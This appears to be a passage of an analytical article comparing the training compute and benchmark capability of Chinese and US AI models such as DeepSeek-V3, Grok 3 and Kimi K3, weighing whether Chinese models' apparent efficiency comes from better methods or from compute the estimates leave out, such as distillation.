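Even exact compute figures for Chinese and US models would not directly measure the gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was trained with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. Yet the two models score similarly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Grok 3 scores 138.7 and the March 2025 version of V3 scores 136.5, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

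That is an extreme case, and it may reflect a poor result for xAI as much as a good one for DeepSeek. GPT-5 scores 150 with less than a fifth of the estimated compute of Grok 3, another US model.

On the same index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If training compute outside China kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would rise 2.5-fold in seven months. The estimated differences in training compute between leading Chinese and American models are often larger than that, so Chinese models look surprisingly good for their compute.

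Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored Kimi K3 at 57.1, close behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9 and Claude Fable 5 at 59.9, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed how much compute they used to train those two models, so the scores can't show how much more efficient K3 is.

According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot's claim that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 refers to the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. With 35 trillion tokens, K3 took about 7 times as much pre-training compute as K2. If Moonshot's figure is right, matching K3 with K2's methods would have taken about 18 times K2's compute. A comparison of FLOP alone would show only the 7-fold increase.

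K3's efficiency gain doesn't show how it compares with American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also improved their methods. If their methods became 2.5 times as efficient over the same period, K3's gain would have brought it no closer to them.

### Real efficiency or uncounted compute

One explanation for strong Chinese models with low compute estimates is that their developers train more efficiently. V4-Flash's base version does well against V3.2's, which supports this. The shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to look for ways to save compute. Epoch AI doubts that this gives Chinese companies a lasting lead in methods, because richer companies can test more ideas and pay researchers more.

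The other explanation is that the estimates leave out much of the compute behind the models. They do leave out experiments, but this can't explain why Chinese models look efficient next to American ones, because estimates for American models leave out experiments too. OpenAI's development multiplier is about 10, higher than those of MiniMax and Z.ai, so counting experiments on both sides would probably widen the compute gap.

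Distillation is a better candidate, because only developers behind the leader have stronger models to learn from. Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the compute needed for a given level of broad capability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Olmo 3's developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most part of that saving.

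Post-training could support either explanation. If Chinese developers use a larger share of their compute for it than American developers do, pre-training estimates make them look more efficient than they are, while a smaller share would make them look less efficient than they are. Neither group publishes enough to show which uses the larger share.

The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. V4-Flash's advantage over V3.2 is hard to attribute to post-training, but DeepSeek may have improved its pre-training data with text from stronger models, and benchmark results don't show whether the gain came from that or from better architecture. Other researchers could test the architecture separately by training small versions of K2 and K3 on the same data, since both designs are public. Moonshot hasn't released its own data, so they couldn't measure how much of its 2.5-fold gain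 came from the data.
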